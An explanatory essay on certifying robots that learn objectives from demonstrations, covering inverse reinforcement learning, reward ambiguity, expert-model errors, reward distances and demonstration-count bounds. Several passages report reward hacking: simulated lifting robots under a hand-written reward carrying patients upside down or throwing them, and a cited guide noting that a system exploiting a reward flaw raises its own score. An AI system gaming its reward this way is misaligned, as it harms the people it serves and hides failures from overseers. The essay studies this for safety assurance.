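# Certifying machines whose objectives are learned from a few demonstrations

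## What does it mean to learn an objective from a few demonstrations, and what does certifying it involve?

Learning from demonstration programs a machine by showing it how to do a task instead of writing instructions for it. A person guides a robot's arm through the task or steers the robot from a distance, and software turns recordings of these demonstrations into behaviour. In one branch, inverse reinforcement learning, the software infers the person's goal from the recordings, expresses it as a scoring rule, and searches for the behaviour that scores best. The machine's objective is therefore an estimate, which may be poor when there are only a few recordings.

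In certification, a manufacturer, an outside testing body or a regulator establishes that a machine is safe enough to sell and use. Engineers ordinarily write down what the machine must do and must never do, then gather evidence that it complies. This method is poorly suited to an objective that the machine infers from demonstrations, because nobody wrote that objective down.

### A robot that lifts patients

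Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of a hospital robot that learns from an expert's demonstrations how to lift patients out of bed. They argued that before a hospital uses the robot, someone should be able to say with high confidence how far its lifting falls short of the best possible by the expert's own standard. If the shortfall is too large, the robot should ask for more demonstrations.

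Their robot is hypothetical, and they ran their experiments on grid mazes and a driving simulator, but real machines are getting close to it. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot move a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention, though some attempts failed.

The example needs a few definitions. A *state*, s, describes the situation at one moment: the angles of the robot's joints, the position of the patient's shoulders and thighs, the load on each arm. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as raising its left forearm by a centimetre. A *policy*, π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. A *reward function*, R, gives each state a score, and Brown and Niekum, like many others in the field, build the score from *features*, which are measurable properties of the state:

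R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The formula multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. A weight is positive for something the expert wants and negative for something the expert avoids. A feature can be a complicated function of the state, so the formula is less restrictive than it looks. But somebody has to choose the features, and if none of them measures pressure on the patient's skin, no set of weights can penalise it.

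The robot tries to maximise the total reward over the whole lift, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

V = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. V is the *value* of the policy. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value is the sum of each feature's expected discounted total under the policy, multiplied by the same weights.

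For example, suppose there are two features, progress towards the wheelchair and pressure on the patient's back, and only two ways to lift. A quick lift accumulates 5 units of progress and 4 of pressure. A slow lift accumulates 4 of progress and 1 of pressure. If the nurse's true weights are 0.6 for progress and −0.4 for pressure, the quick lift has a value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4 and the slow one 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.0, so the nurse lifts slowly. A robot that lifts quickly has a *policy loss* of 0.6, the gap between the best available value and its own, measured with the nurse's weights.

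### From recordings to a reward

Engineers can choose the weights themselves, and often do, but a reward that sounds sensible can favour terrible behaviour. Miller and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand, and for comparison they trained a simpler version of their system. The simpler version rewarded the simulated robot for bringing the patient closer to the wheelchair, and gave the robot less information about where its body was in relation to the patient's. On the longer of two transfers, one of five training runs produced a robot that carried the simulated patient upside down by the ankles. Two produced robots that threw the patient into the air, one produced a robot that flipped the patient through a full turn, and one succeeded. The full system rewarded transport only while the robot's arms stayed close to the patient's body. The designers also had to correct the reward for accurate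 placement. When they gave it at every time step, the robot rushed to the chair to collect it for longer, and placed the patient less precisely.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the expert's conduct instead. It has three steps.

First, watch. The software records an expert doing the task and stores each lift as a sequence of states and actions.

The software next looks for weights under which the expert's choices would have been good ones. In the invented example, p is the size of the penalty on pressure and 1 − p is the weight on progress. (Brown and Niekum also make the sizes of the weights add up to 1, because doubling every weight changes no decision.) The slow lift beats the quick one whenever p is greater than a quarter, so if a nurse always lifts slowly, the software can infer only that p is greater than a quarter. Similar ambiguity arises throughout the method.

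In the last step, optimisation, the software selects one set of weights, or a range of plausible ones, and computes a policy that earns a high total.

In practice, inferring the objective alternates with optimising a policy for it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual loop, which adjusts the objective's weights, finds a policy that does well under them, and repeats until neither changes much.

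When there are few recordings, a single unusual one can change how the robot behaves. Suppose the nurse hurried one lift on a busy night, and that recording pulls the estimate of p down to 0.2. Under those weights the quick lift scores 3.2 and the slow one 3.0, so the robot always lifts patients quickly.

### Robots that copy

Imitation learning leaves the reward out. The software takes the recorded pairs of state and action and fits a policy that reproduces them, much as one fits a curve to points. (Many roboticists call this behaviour cloning, and use "imitation learning" for the whole family of methods.)

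*Principles of Robot Autonomy* illustrates the difference between copying an expert and inferring a reward with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A robot that copies learns to turn right at a particular junction, but doesn't learn what to do at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that infers a reward might learn that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, and could apply that preference on streets that were not in the demonstrations.

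Copying can also fail because small errors compound. An error puts the robot in a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger. In the hospital, for example, the patient slips two centimetres, and no recorded lift includes a patient who has slipped. Low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success once the robot is acting on its own decisions, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), behaviour cloning also optimises agreement with the demonstrated actions rather than total reward, so it has no explicit mechanism for doing better than the demonstrator.

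Another reason to prefer a reward is that it is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior", according to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A reward may also still apply when the body is different. A nurse's technique protects a human spine, which the robot does not have. When Miller and colleagues tried to collect demonstrations by having an expert operate the robot remotely through a high-fidelity puppet, the mannequin slipped faster than the operator could react. A robot given the nurse's objective could in principle find its own way to achieve it.

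These advantages require more computation than copying, which needs one round of curve fitting. Brown and Niekum say a main drawback of their method is that the software must solve the whole planning problem again for each candidate reward.

Many current robots that have "learned from demonstration" copy actions and infer no reward. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works, most of them on robots whose control software was developed from models trained on images and text. It finds that the default way to adapt such a model to a particular robot is supervised fine-tuning, which is copying. *EXIMO* (2026) likewise describes large-scale behavioural cloning as widely adopted for robots that handle objects. The closest real system to the patient-lifting robot, described in *Dual-arm Motion Generation for Repositioning Care based on Deep Predictive Learning* (2024),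 also copies. An operator wearing motion-capture sensors steers a humanoid as it slides one hand under a patient's neck and raises the upper body, and a neural network learns from the recorded images, torques and joint angles.

A copying robot has no learned reward for a certifier to inspect, but much else about certification still applies. Brown and Niekum's bound on policy loss works for any policy, so a certifier could apply it to a copying robot if someone supplies the features and separately infers plausible rewards from the demonstrations. Testing has the same limits for both kinds of robot, because a tester sees only behaviour. External safety limits also apply to both, because they act on the robot's commands, and both raise the same legal questions when they learn after sale.

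### What a certifier does

Certification involves much the same steps for any machine. It starts with *hazards*, the ways the machine could hurt someone. The mannequin experiments suggest that, with the patient-lifting robot, the person could slip, the robot could overbalance or the wheelchair could tip. Engineers turn each hazard into measurable *requirements*, such as a maximum force on the patient's neck, and then collect evidence for each requirement. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) compared recent standards and rules for AI and autonomous machines and found that all of them presuppose this chain of hazards, requirements, metrics and traceable evidence.

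NASA's systems engineering guidance distinguishes two kinds of checking, verification and validation. *Verification* proves that a product complies with each of its requirements, which are written as "shall" statements. *Validation* shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment and meets the expectations of customers and other stakeholders.

A product can pass verification and fail validation. In Miller and colleagues' simulator, the wheelchair was fixed in place, and some policies pushed hard against it while lowering the patient. Those policies could satisfy a requirement that the patient end up seated in the simulated chair, but they would have tipped over a real one. The researchers had to enlarge the virtual chair's outline so that the robot learned to keep clear of it.

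The remaining task is to control changes. Approved specifications, drawings and parts lists form a baseline, and engineers judge every later modification against it. NASA warns that modifications made without a verified baseline could be costly or cause major performance problems.

A learned objective leaves this scheme without a trusted specification. Most verification techniques, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out, need a specification that reflects the requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "specification bottleneck", since formal proof needs properties to prove, testing needs criteria to judge by, and monitoring needs conditions to watch for. For the patient-lifting robot, the fullest available statement of a good lift is the learned reward, which is itself in doubt. The robot in the earlier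 example, which took the penalty on pressure to be 0.2, has zero policy loss when checked against its own weights, because it chooses the lift that scores highest. By the nurse's weights, it loses 0.6 on every lift. Checking the robot against its own weights therefore shows that the optimiser works, but not whether it is optimising the right objective.

Engineers can write some requirements without any learning, including limits on force and a working emergency stop. The trade-offs that the weights express, such as how much discomfort a faster lift is worth, are much harder to write down. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, considered hand-written rewards, copied demonstrations and rewards learned from demonstrations, and concluded that no one can guarantee with any of them that the objective matches what the designers want. Bharadhwaj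 proposes that human auditors watch the robot work, mark each stretch of behaviour as acceptable or not, and publish the proportions for each task. This shifts much of the work from verification to validation, and makes the result depend on which situations the auditors happen to see.

### When the learning happens

The certifier's position also depends on when the robot learns and who teaches it.

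In the simplest case, the maker learns the objective in the factory and freezes it before sale. The weights may be wrong, but they don't change. The maker holds every demonstration, and a certifier can ask to see them. Each robot sold has the same objective as the one that was checked, so the usual idea of a baseline still applies.

Some makers will want to relearn the objective after sale, using data from robots in service, and send it out as an update. The closest practice that Kadam and Parsa describe is RECAP, a training method that combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts. On the hardest of the tasks tried, which included folding laundry and making espresso, it more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate. Such gains give makers a strong reason to keep training. For a patient-lifting robot, however, an update could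 alter the balance between speed and pressure that the certifier examined. The maker still controls the data and the timing, so it can test each update before release.

The customer may also do the teaching on site. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of this situation. The participants will be nurses, therapists, relatives and others who care for older adults and have no background in robotics. Over up to three visits to a realistic home, they will teach a pair of robot arms household tasks, and on the last visit they will invent the tasks themselves. No robotics expert will give live advice, but participants can watch the robot replay what it has learned, either physically or in augmented reality. The study's software models the demonstrated movements and infers no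 reward, but a robot that inferred one would pose the same problem for certification. When the maker applies for a certificate, neither the task nor the demonstrations exist yet, so a certifier can examine the teaching procedure and any fixed limits around it, but not the objective.

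## Can a certifier inspect the learned reward and see whether it is right?

If the machine learns its objective in the factory and the maker freezes it before sale, a certifier can ask to read the reward function. A linear reward may be a short list of weights. But many different rewards, some of them absurd, fit any set of demonstrations, so a certifier who finds that the learned reward fits them still doesn't know whether the expert shares it.

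### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy. The simplest case is a reward of zero in every state. Every policy then earns zero, so all of them are optimal, including whatever the nurse did.

They also worked out exactly which rewards explain a given policy. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy afterwards. A reward explains the expert if, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

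Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s, a)

Each inequality is linear in the rewards, so together they define a region with flat sides. Further demonstrations add inequalities and shrink the region, but it always contains the zero reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from worse ones, which they called a heuristic.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes no decision. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

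*Potential-based shaping* is harder to spot. It applies to rewards that may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole lift the added terms cancel, except for a constant that depends only on the starting state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 when the patient is hanging in mid-air and 0 otherwise. The robot gains 9 on entering the mid-air state. If it leaves one step later, it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the total is zero. If it holds the patient up for longer, it loses 1 at each extra step, and the discounted total is still zero. A certifier who read this reward would see a large bonus for holding a patient in mid-air and might refuse the certificate, although the bonus does not affect the robot's behaviour. Shaping can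 also make a dangerous reward look harmless.

Two reward functions can also assign different rewards to an action's possible outcomes yet give the action the same average reward. For example, at one point in a lift, a robot might either raise the patient or pause to adjust its grip, with a reward of −2 for pausing. If it raises the patient, the patient slips one time in ten. A sensible reward function gives −10 for a slip and 0 for a clean lift, while a perverse one gives +8 for a slip and −2 for a clean lift. Raising the patient averages −1 under both, which is better than pausing, so a demonstration in which a nurse raises the patient is consistent with either function.

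In a ward with slippery sheets, the patient slips three times in ten. Raising the patient now averages −3 under the sensible reward, so the robot pauses. Under the perverse reward it averages +1, so the robot goes ahead. Changing the discount factor can cause a similar problem in the shaping example. With γ at 0.5, the +9 on entering and the −10 on leaving a step later add up to +4 after discounting, so the robot has a real incentive to dangle the patient.

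Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds generally for the usual methods. The ambiguity is harmless if the robot uses the reward in the conditions where it learned it and the assumptions about the expert hold. If the outcome probabilities or the discount factor differ at all, the learned reward is no longer guaranteed to lead to the right policy. Rewards that fitted the expert equally well in the old conditions can be a distance of 1 apart in the new ones, the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem describes what the data permit, and an algorithm restricted to a few sensible features would probably never select a reward that favors slips. Still, a certificate based on a learned reward ought to state the conditions in which the maker learned it.

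### Two rewards on one ward

The rewards in the examples so far are equivalent in the original setting. Demonstrations can also fit rewards that aren't equivalent there, because an expert never visits every state. In a small ward, for example, a robot might carry a patient to a wheelchair, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. It can't enter the square with the bed.

| Start | Corridor | Wheelchair |
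|---|---|---|
| Linen store | Bed | Hose |
| Sink | Desk | Doorway |

Two candidate rewards both give 10 for reaching the wheelchair, where the task ends, and −1 for entering an ordinary square. The *indifferent* reward also gives −1 for entering the square with the hose, while the *cautious* reward gives −8. This example omits discounting, which makes no difference to the point.

In every demonstration, the nurse goes from the start along the corridor to the wheelchair, earning 9 under either reward. Going the other way round the bed would earn 5 under the indifferent reward and −2 under the cautious one. Both rewards therefore explain every recording perfectly, however many there are.

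When the robot starts at the doorway, crossing the hose earns 9 under the indifferent reward and 2 under the cautious one, while the longer route past the desk earns 5 under both. A robot with the indifferent reward therefore goes up, over the hose, while one with the cautious reward goes left, past the desk. If the hose carries a patient's oxygen, crossing it could seriously harm the patient.

Reading the reward helps here, because a certifier who sees −1 beside the hose knows what a hose is for and can object. That knowledge comes from outside the demonstrations, and the certifier can use it only if the reward has a readable entry for the hose.

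### Goals and mistakes

The example so far assumes that the nurse makes no mistakes. Real experts get tired and misjudge things, so the software has to decide which of their actions reveal a goal and which are errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much of a person's reward anyone could work out from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward and a *planner* that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. They then suppose that the software already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so more observation would add nothing.

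Even then, any reward fits the nurse's behavior, given a suitable planner. The nurse may have no goals and simply produce these movements, may want only to make these exact movements and succeed every time, or may want to avoid them and choose the worst available action at every step. More generally, if a reward and a planner together explain the nurse's behavior, so do the negated reward and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. For example, a nurse who tries to protect patients and usually succeeds behaves exactly like one who tries to harm them and usually fails.

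Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The three odd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Negating both halves of a pair also adds almost nothing to its length. If the software has no way to choose among rewards, any policy it adopts could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst possible policy.

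They also argued, less convincingly, that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones. They call this a conjecture and cite as evidence the intricacy of human bias, disagreement between cultures about what is rational, and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory. A true account of the nurse may well be long, but for the argument to hold, it must be longer than the shortest program that reproduces the nurse's behaviour. That program may include the nurse's goals and habits, since they produced the behaviour. This objection doesn't affect the point about negation, because a reward and its opposite are still equally simple.

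Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the software needs assumptions that observation cannot supply, and they hope that a few minimal ones will be enough. A certifier has many such assumptions available. For example, the certifier can reasonably assume that a qualified nurse is trying not to hurt patients and usually succeeds, and can check this against training records and injury rates. This assumption rules out the empty and the negated rewards, but it doesn't settle whether the nurse lifts slowly for the patient's comfort or because of a sore shoulder, and the weight on pressure depends on which it is.

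### When the model of the expert is wrong

In practice the software adopts a fixed model of how experts behave. The simplest model makes the expert perfect. A common alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more likely but any action is possible:

probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q is calculated as if the expert acts optimally after the first action, and β sets how consistent the expert is. In the earlier example, the slow lift was worth 2.0 to the nurse and the quick one 1.4. The nurse would lift slowly about 65% of the time with β at 1 and about 95% of the time with β at 5.

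An inconsistent expert can be more informative than a perfect one. A nurse who always lifts slowly shows only that lifting slowly is better. If the nurse lifts slowly 65% of the time, that frequency also shows how much better, provided the model of the nurse's choices is right.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the model each method tolerates. A wrong β does no harm, because it scales every gap in value by the same factor, which changes no decision. The Boltzmann model also yields the right optimal policies for any expert who sometimes takes every action but takes the best one most often. The model of a perfect expert tolerates no error. None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of outcomes, where even a mild mistake can produce a very large error in the reward. Mistakes about discounting are likely, because the standard models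 assume a constant discount factor, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming the expert was Boltzmann-rational did far more damage than the expert's irrationality itself. In one simulated grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. Software that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one.

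The software may also be wrong about which options the expert had, and such errors can be catastrophic. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this problem. For example, if a nurse lifts a patient by hand because the hoist is broken, but the software assumes the hoist was working, it will infer that the nurse dislikes hoists.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They did prove a bad worst case: with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small change in the expert's behaviour can throw the inferred reward off by a large fraction of the possible range. But the change has to affect precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They then assumed *log-concavity*, which means roughly that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive,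 raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Under that assumption they proved that

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the expert

The error in the model measures how badly it predicts the expert's actions (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. A better model of the expert therefore lowers the guaranteed upper bound on the error in the reward.

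To test this with people, the researchers had ten volunteers play a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and treated it as the true expert, then gave the software a series of models of the expert, each closer to that policy than the last. The reward estimate improved as the models did, with no sudden failures.

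The two groups measure different things. Hong and colleagues set aside the problem that several rewards may fit the demonstrations equally well. In each of their experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, and object that two rewards can have similar parameters and still favour very different behaviour. The optimistic result from Hong and colleagues is therefore more relevant to a robot with one unknown trade-off, such as speed against pressure, than to one whose reward is a large neural network.

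The guarantee can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the model when an expert misjudges how the world responds. With five possible actions, rewards no larger than 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a misjudgement of 0.01 in the probabilities, their bound is 10, although random guessing among the five actions would give an error of at most 1.6. They also warn that someone who relies on the result when log-concavity fails could unknowingly get a catastrophically bad reward, and they give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails.

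### Watching the expert in more than one setting

Engineers can reduce the ambiguity by changing the situation and watching again. On the ward, they can have the nurse start at the doorway. If the nurse takes a detour of five ordinary squares to avoid the hose, the score for the hose must be −5 or lower. If they then lengthen the detour, and the nurse still takes it at ten squares but crosses the hose when it reaches twenty, the score lies between −20 and −10. Testing a detour of fifteen squares would halve that range, and so on.

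Amin and Singh proved that if the experimenter can choose how actions lead from state to state, a small number of experiments is enough to recover the reward to any chosen precision, apart from its scale and a constant. The number needed grows only logarithmically as the number of states rises or the permitted error shrinks. For this to hold, the expert must act optimally, the reward must depend only on the state, and in the basic version the experimenter must see what the expert would do in every state. More realistically, only certain settings are available. A hospital can vary the height of the bed, the fabric of the sheets or the weight of a mannequin, but it can't vary gravity or ask a nurse to lift a real patient in a deliberately dangerous way. For such cases, Amin and Singh showed that choosing the most informative available setting each time is close to the best strategy.

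Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that two settings are typically enough for experts who choose with some randomness, in a way close to the Boltzmann model. The settings must share the same reward but differ in their discount factors or in the probabilities of outcomes, T. The precise condition concerns functions w and w̃ that assign a number to each state. It requires that the equation

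w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

should hold for every state and action only when the functions are constant. Each side is a change to the reward that would leave behaviour in one of the settings unaltered. If no change except a constant can hide in both, the two sets of behaviour together determine the reward up to that constant. The bonus for dangling a patient illustrates this, since it cancels when γ is 0.9 but not when γ is 0.5. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts, and also covers two experts who work in the same environment with different discount factors.

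A certifier cannot directly observe a nurse's discount factor, though. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied the case where the discount factors are unknown. In a toy problem with two experts, the researchers found a reward that reproduced the experts' behaviour for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

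The recovery theorems of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also assume that the experts' complete policies are known. A handful of recordings gives only a rough estimate of those policies, especially in states the experts rarely visit. A certifier should therefore ask how varied the demonstrations were as well as how many there were, since ten lifts on ten different beds may well reveal more than a hundred on one.

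### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Since equivalent rewards can look quite different, comparing them number by number is misleading. Researchers have developed distances that ignore the harmless differences.

EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, first converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over some chosen distribution of situations and actions:

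distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance limits how much a robot can lose by optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

On the ward, both rewards depend only on the square that the robot enters, so standardising them just subtracts a constant. If each of the eight open squares counts equally, the correlation between the indifferent and cautious rewards is 0.87 and the distance is 0.26. The two rewards are identical on the squares in the demonstrations, so whoever chooses the distribution can make the distance 0 by counting only those squares.

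*STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances that also allow for rewards moving between the possible outcomes of an action. Each distance uses the probabilities of those outcomes to put both rewards in standard form, divides each by its size so that scale doesn't matter, and measures how far apart the results are. Skalse and Abate proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, and that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. These guarantees apply to one environment and discount factor at a time.

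Most uses of such distances compare a candidate reward with one known to be correct. Gleave and colleagues found that the distance from a learned reward to the true one predicted how well a robot trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used EPIC to compare rewards computed by a model trained on images and text with rewards that the researchers had defined. A certifier has no true reward for lifting patients, so can measure only the distance between candidates.

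A maker could still learn the reward several times, from different nurses or different halves of the recordings, and report the distances between the results. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, two candidates that are 0.26 apart cannot both be within 0.12 of the true reward. A large distance therefore proves that at least one candidate is wrong. All the candidates may share the same error, so close agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. A certifier could also measure how far an update has moved the objective from the version that earlier evidence supported.

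### Reading the weights

A short list of weights is the easiest kind of reward to inspect. A certifier can see whether pressure on the skin has a negative weight, and whether the list includes a feature for the patient's breathing tube. Restricting the reward to a few features also removes much of the ambiguity, because most shaping terms can't be written as a combination of those features.

The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret. They depend on units, so a weight on pressure in kilopascals is a thousand times the equivalent weight in pascals. If pressure on the back and pressure on the thighs always rose together in the demonstrations, the recordings determine only their combined penalty, and the software may put all of it on the thighs. The nurse who always lifted slowly showed only that the penalty p was above 0.25. If the maker's file gives p as 0.6, that figure came from the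 selection method, and any value between 0.25 and 1 would also fit the demonstrations, so the certifier should ask for the range as well as the number.

Neural-network rewards have no such list. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to examine them. One uses shaping to turn the reward into an equivalent that is easier to visualise, and the other judges the reward by the behaviour of a policy trained on it. Shaping makes use of the same ambiguity that makes raw rewards misleading, but a picture of a reward over camera images and dozens of joint angles can show only a small part of it.

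Recent audits mostly probe a network from outside. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests reward models for chatbots, which score written answers, by altering the text and checking statistically whether the models' judgements get worse. Changes to the style of the answers harmed those judgements more than controlled changes to the questions did, and the researchers suspect that some models rely on superficial word matching instead of meaning. The pattern of weaknesses varied a good deal between models. Such models usually learn from people's preferences, so the findings don't carry over directly to rewards inferred from demonstrations. The method might still apply, since a tester could change the colour of the patient's gown and see whether the robot's score for an identical lift changes.

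*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with rewards, recommends logging every attempt in full, including the score for each component of the reward, and then examining the behaviour. A system that learns to exploit a flaw in its reward gets a higher score, so the score cannot reveal the problem.

The closest work on robots is *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), in which a neural network scores a robot's planned actions from a predicted video of the result. The researchers trained a second network, called a risk auditor, to flag plans that the first was likely to overrate. It learned from plans that had high predicted scores but went badly when a robot carried them out. The auditor therefore depends on a separate measure of how well each real attempt went. For patient lifting, someone would first have to decide what counts as a good lift and score many real attempts, including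 bad ones.

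## How many demonstrations are enough to guarantee performance?

A maker who cannot prove that the robot learned the expert's reward may still be able to prove that the robot does well by that reward, whatever it is. Such a proof puts an upper bound on the policy loss after a given number of demonstrations. Some bounds hold for every possible expert but can require more than a million demonstrations. Others require only a handful because they consider only rewards that seem plausible, so a certifier has to ask what makes those rewards plausible.

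### Guarantees for any expert

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows how a robot can match an expert's performance without identifying the correct reward weights. A policy's value depends only on its feature totals and the weights, so a robot whose totals match the nurse's gets as much reward as the nurse under any weights. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps until the expert has almost no advantage left.

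The software can only estimate the nurse's totals, by averaging m recordings. For m independent measurements between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average misses the true average by more than τ:

chance of a miss ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m)

With k features there are k averages that could miss, so Abbeel and Ng multiply this chance by k. They choose τ small enough to keep the resulting error in value within a tolerance ε, and solve for the number of recordings:

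m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

With that many demonstrations, the robot's value falls short of the expert's by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose there are four features (k = 4), γ is 0.95, the tolerance ε is 0.1 and the permitted chance of failure is 5%. Then 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² is 8/0.005², or 320,000. Multiplying this by the logarithm of 8/0.05, which is about 5.075, gives 1,624,056 required demonstrations. A hospital that recorded a lift every ten minutes, day and night, would need about 31 years to collect them.

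*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) gives the same figure in a table for grid mazes with four features and 95% confidence. The table does not give a discount factor, but 0.95 reproduces its numbers.

The requirement is so large mainly because of the squared term. Halving the tolerance quadruples the requirement, and raising γ to 0.99, which makes the robot look about five times further ahead, multiplies it by 25. A tolerance of 0.1 is also strict, because with γ at 0.95 the largest possible loss is 20. A maker who could accept a loss of 1 would need 16,241 demonstrations, which is still far more than anyone will record.

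Syed and Schapire proved a similar bound for a different algorithm in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. Brown and Niekum describe it as tighter, yet in the table by Trinh and colleagues it requires 3,654,126 demonstrations, more than twice as many as the older bound. Which bound is tighter depends on the number of features, k. Without other sources of error, the newer formula has 18 where the older one has 2k, so it requires fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features.

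Abbeel and Ng's theorem compares the robot with the expert, and Syed and Schapire point out that a robot that matches a poor expert will do almost as badly. Their own algorithm can do better than the expert if the designers know in advance which features are good and which are bad. Both algorithms can return a mixture of policies, from which the robot picks one at random at the start of each task. Such a robot could lift half its patients too fast and half too slowly, and still match the feature totals of a nurse who lifts everyone at a moderate speed. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer can instead examine the policies and choose an acceptable one.

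In practice, far fewer demonstrations are often enough. On grids of 128 by 128 squares, Abbeel and Ng found that their software came close to the expert's performance after a few recorded paths. In a driving simulator, it learned to imitate each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The formula requires many more demonstrations because it must hold for the worst possible combination of expert, reward and environment.

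Better proofs can lower the numbers, but not below certain minimums. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the known minimums for imitation learning. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the worst-case number of demonstrations grows at least in proportion to H/ε, where H is the number of steps in the task and ε is the tolerance. If the expert's choices vary, it grows at least in proportion to 1/ε². So for a nurse whose lifts vary, halving the tolerance quadruples the minimum worst-case requirement, whatever the algorithm.

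### Counting only plausible rewards

Brown and Niekum needed far fewer demonstrations because they did not require the guarantee to hold for every reward. Their Bayesian method starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each set of weights before any demonstrations, and updates it using the demonstrations. Their prior is uniform, so every set of weights starts out equally probable.

The update uses the Boltzmann model of the expert, with the consistency parameter β renamed c. A reward gains probability if the recorded actions have high values under it compared with the alternatives:

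P(recordings | R) = product over recorded steps of exp(c × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c × Q(s, b))

The sum is over every action b that the expert could have taken. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward given the recordings.

The posterior usually has no simple formula, so the software samples from it. It starts with some set of weights, changes them slightly, solves the planning problem for the new weights, and either adopts them or keeps the old ones, depending on how probable the new ones are. Over thousands of steps, it visits each set of weights about in proportion to its posterior probability. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps in their mazes, discarded the first hundred and kept every twentieth sample after that.

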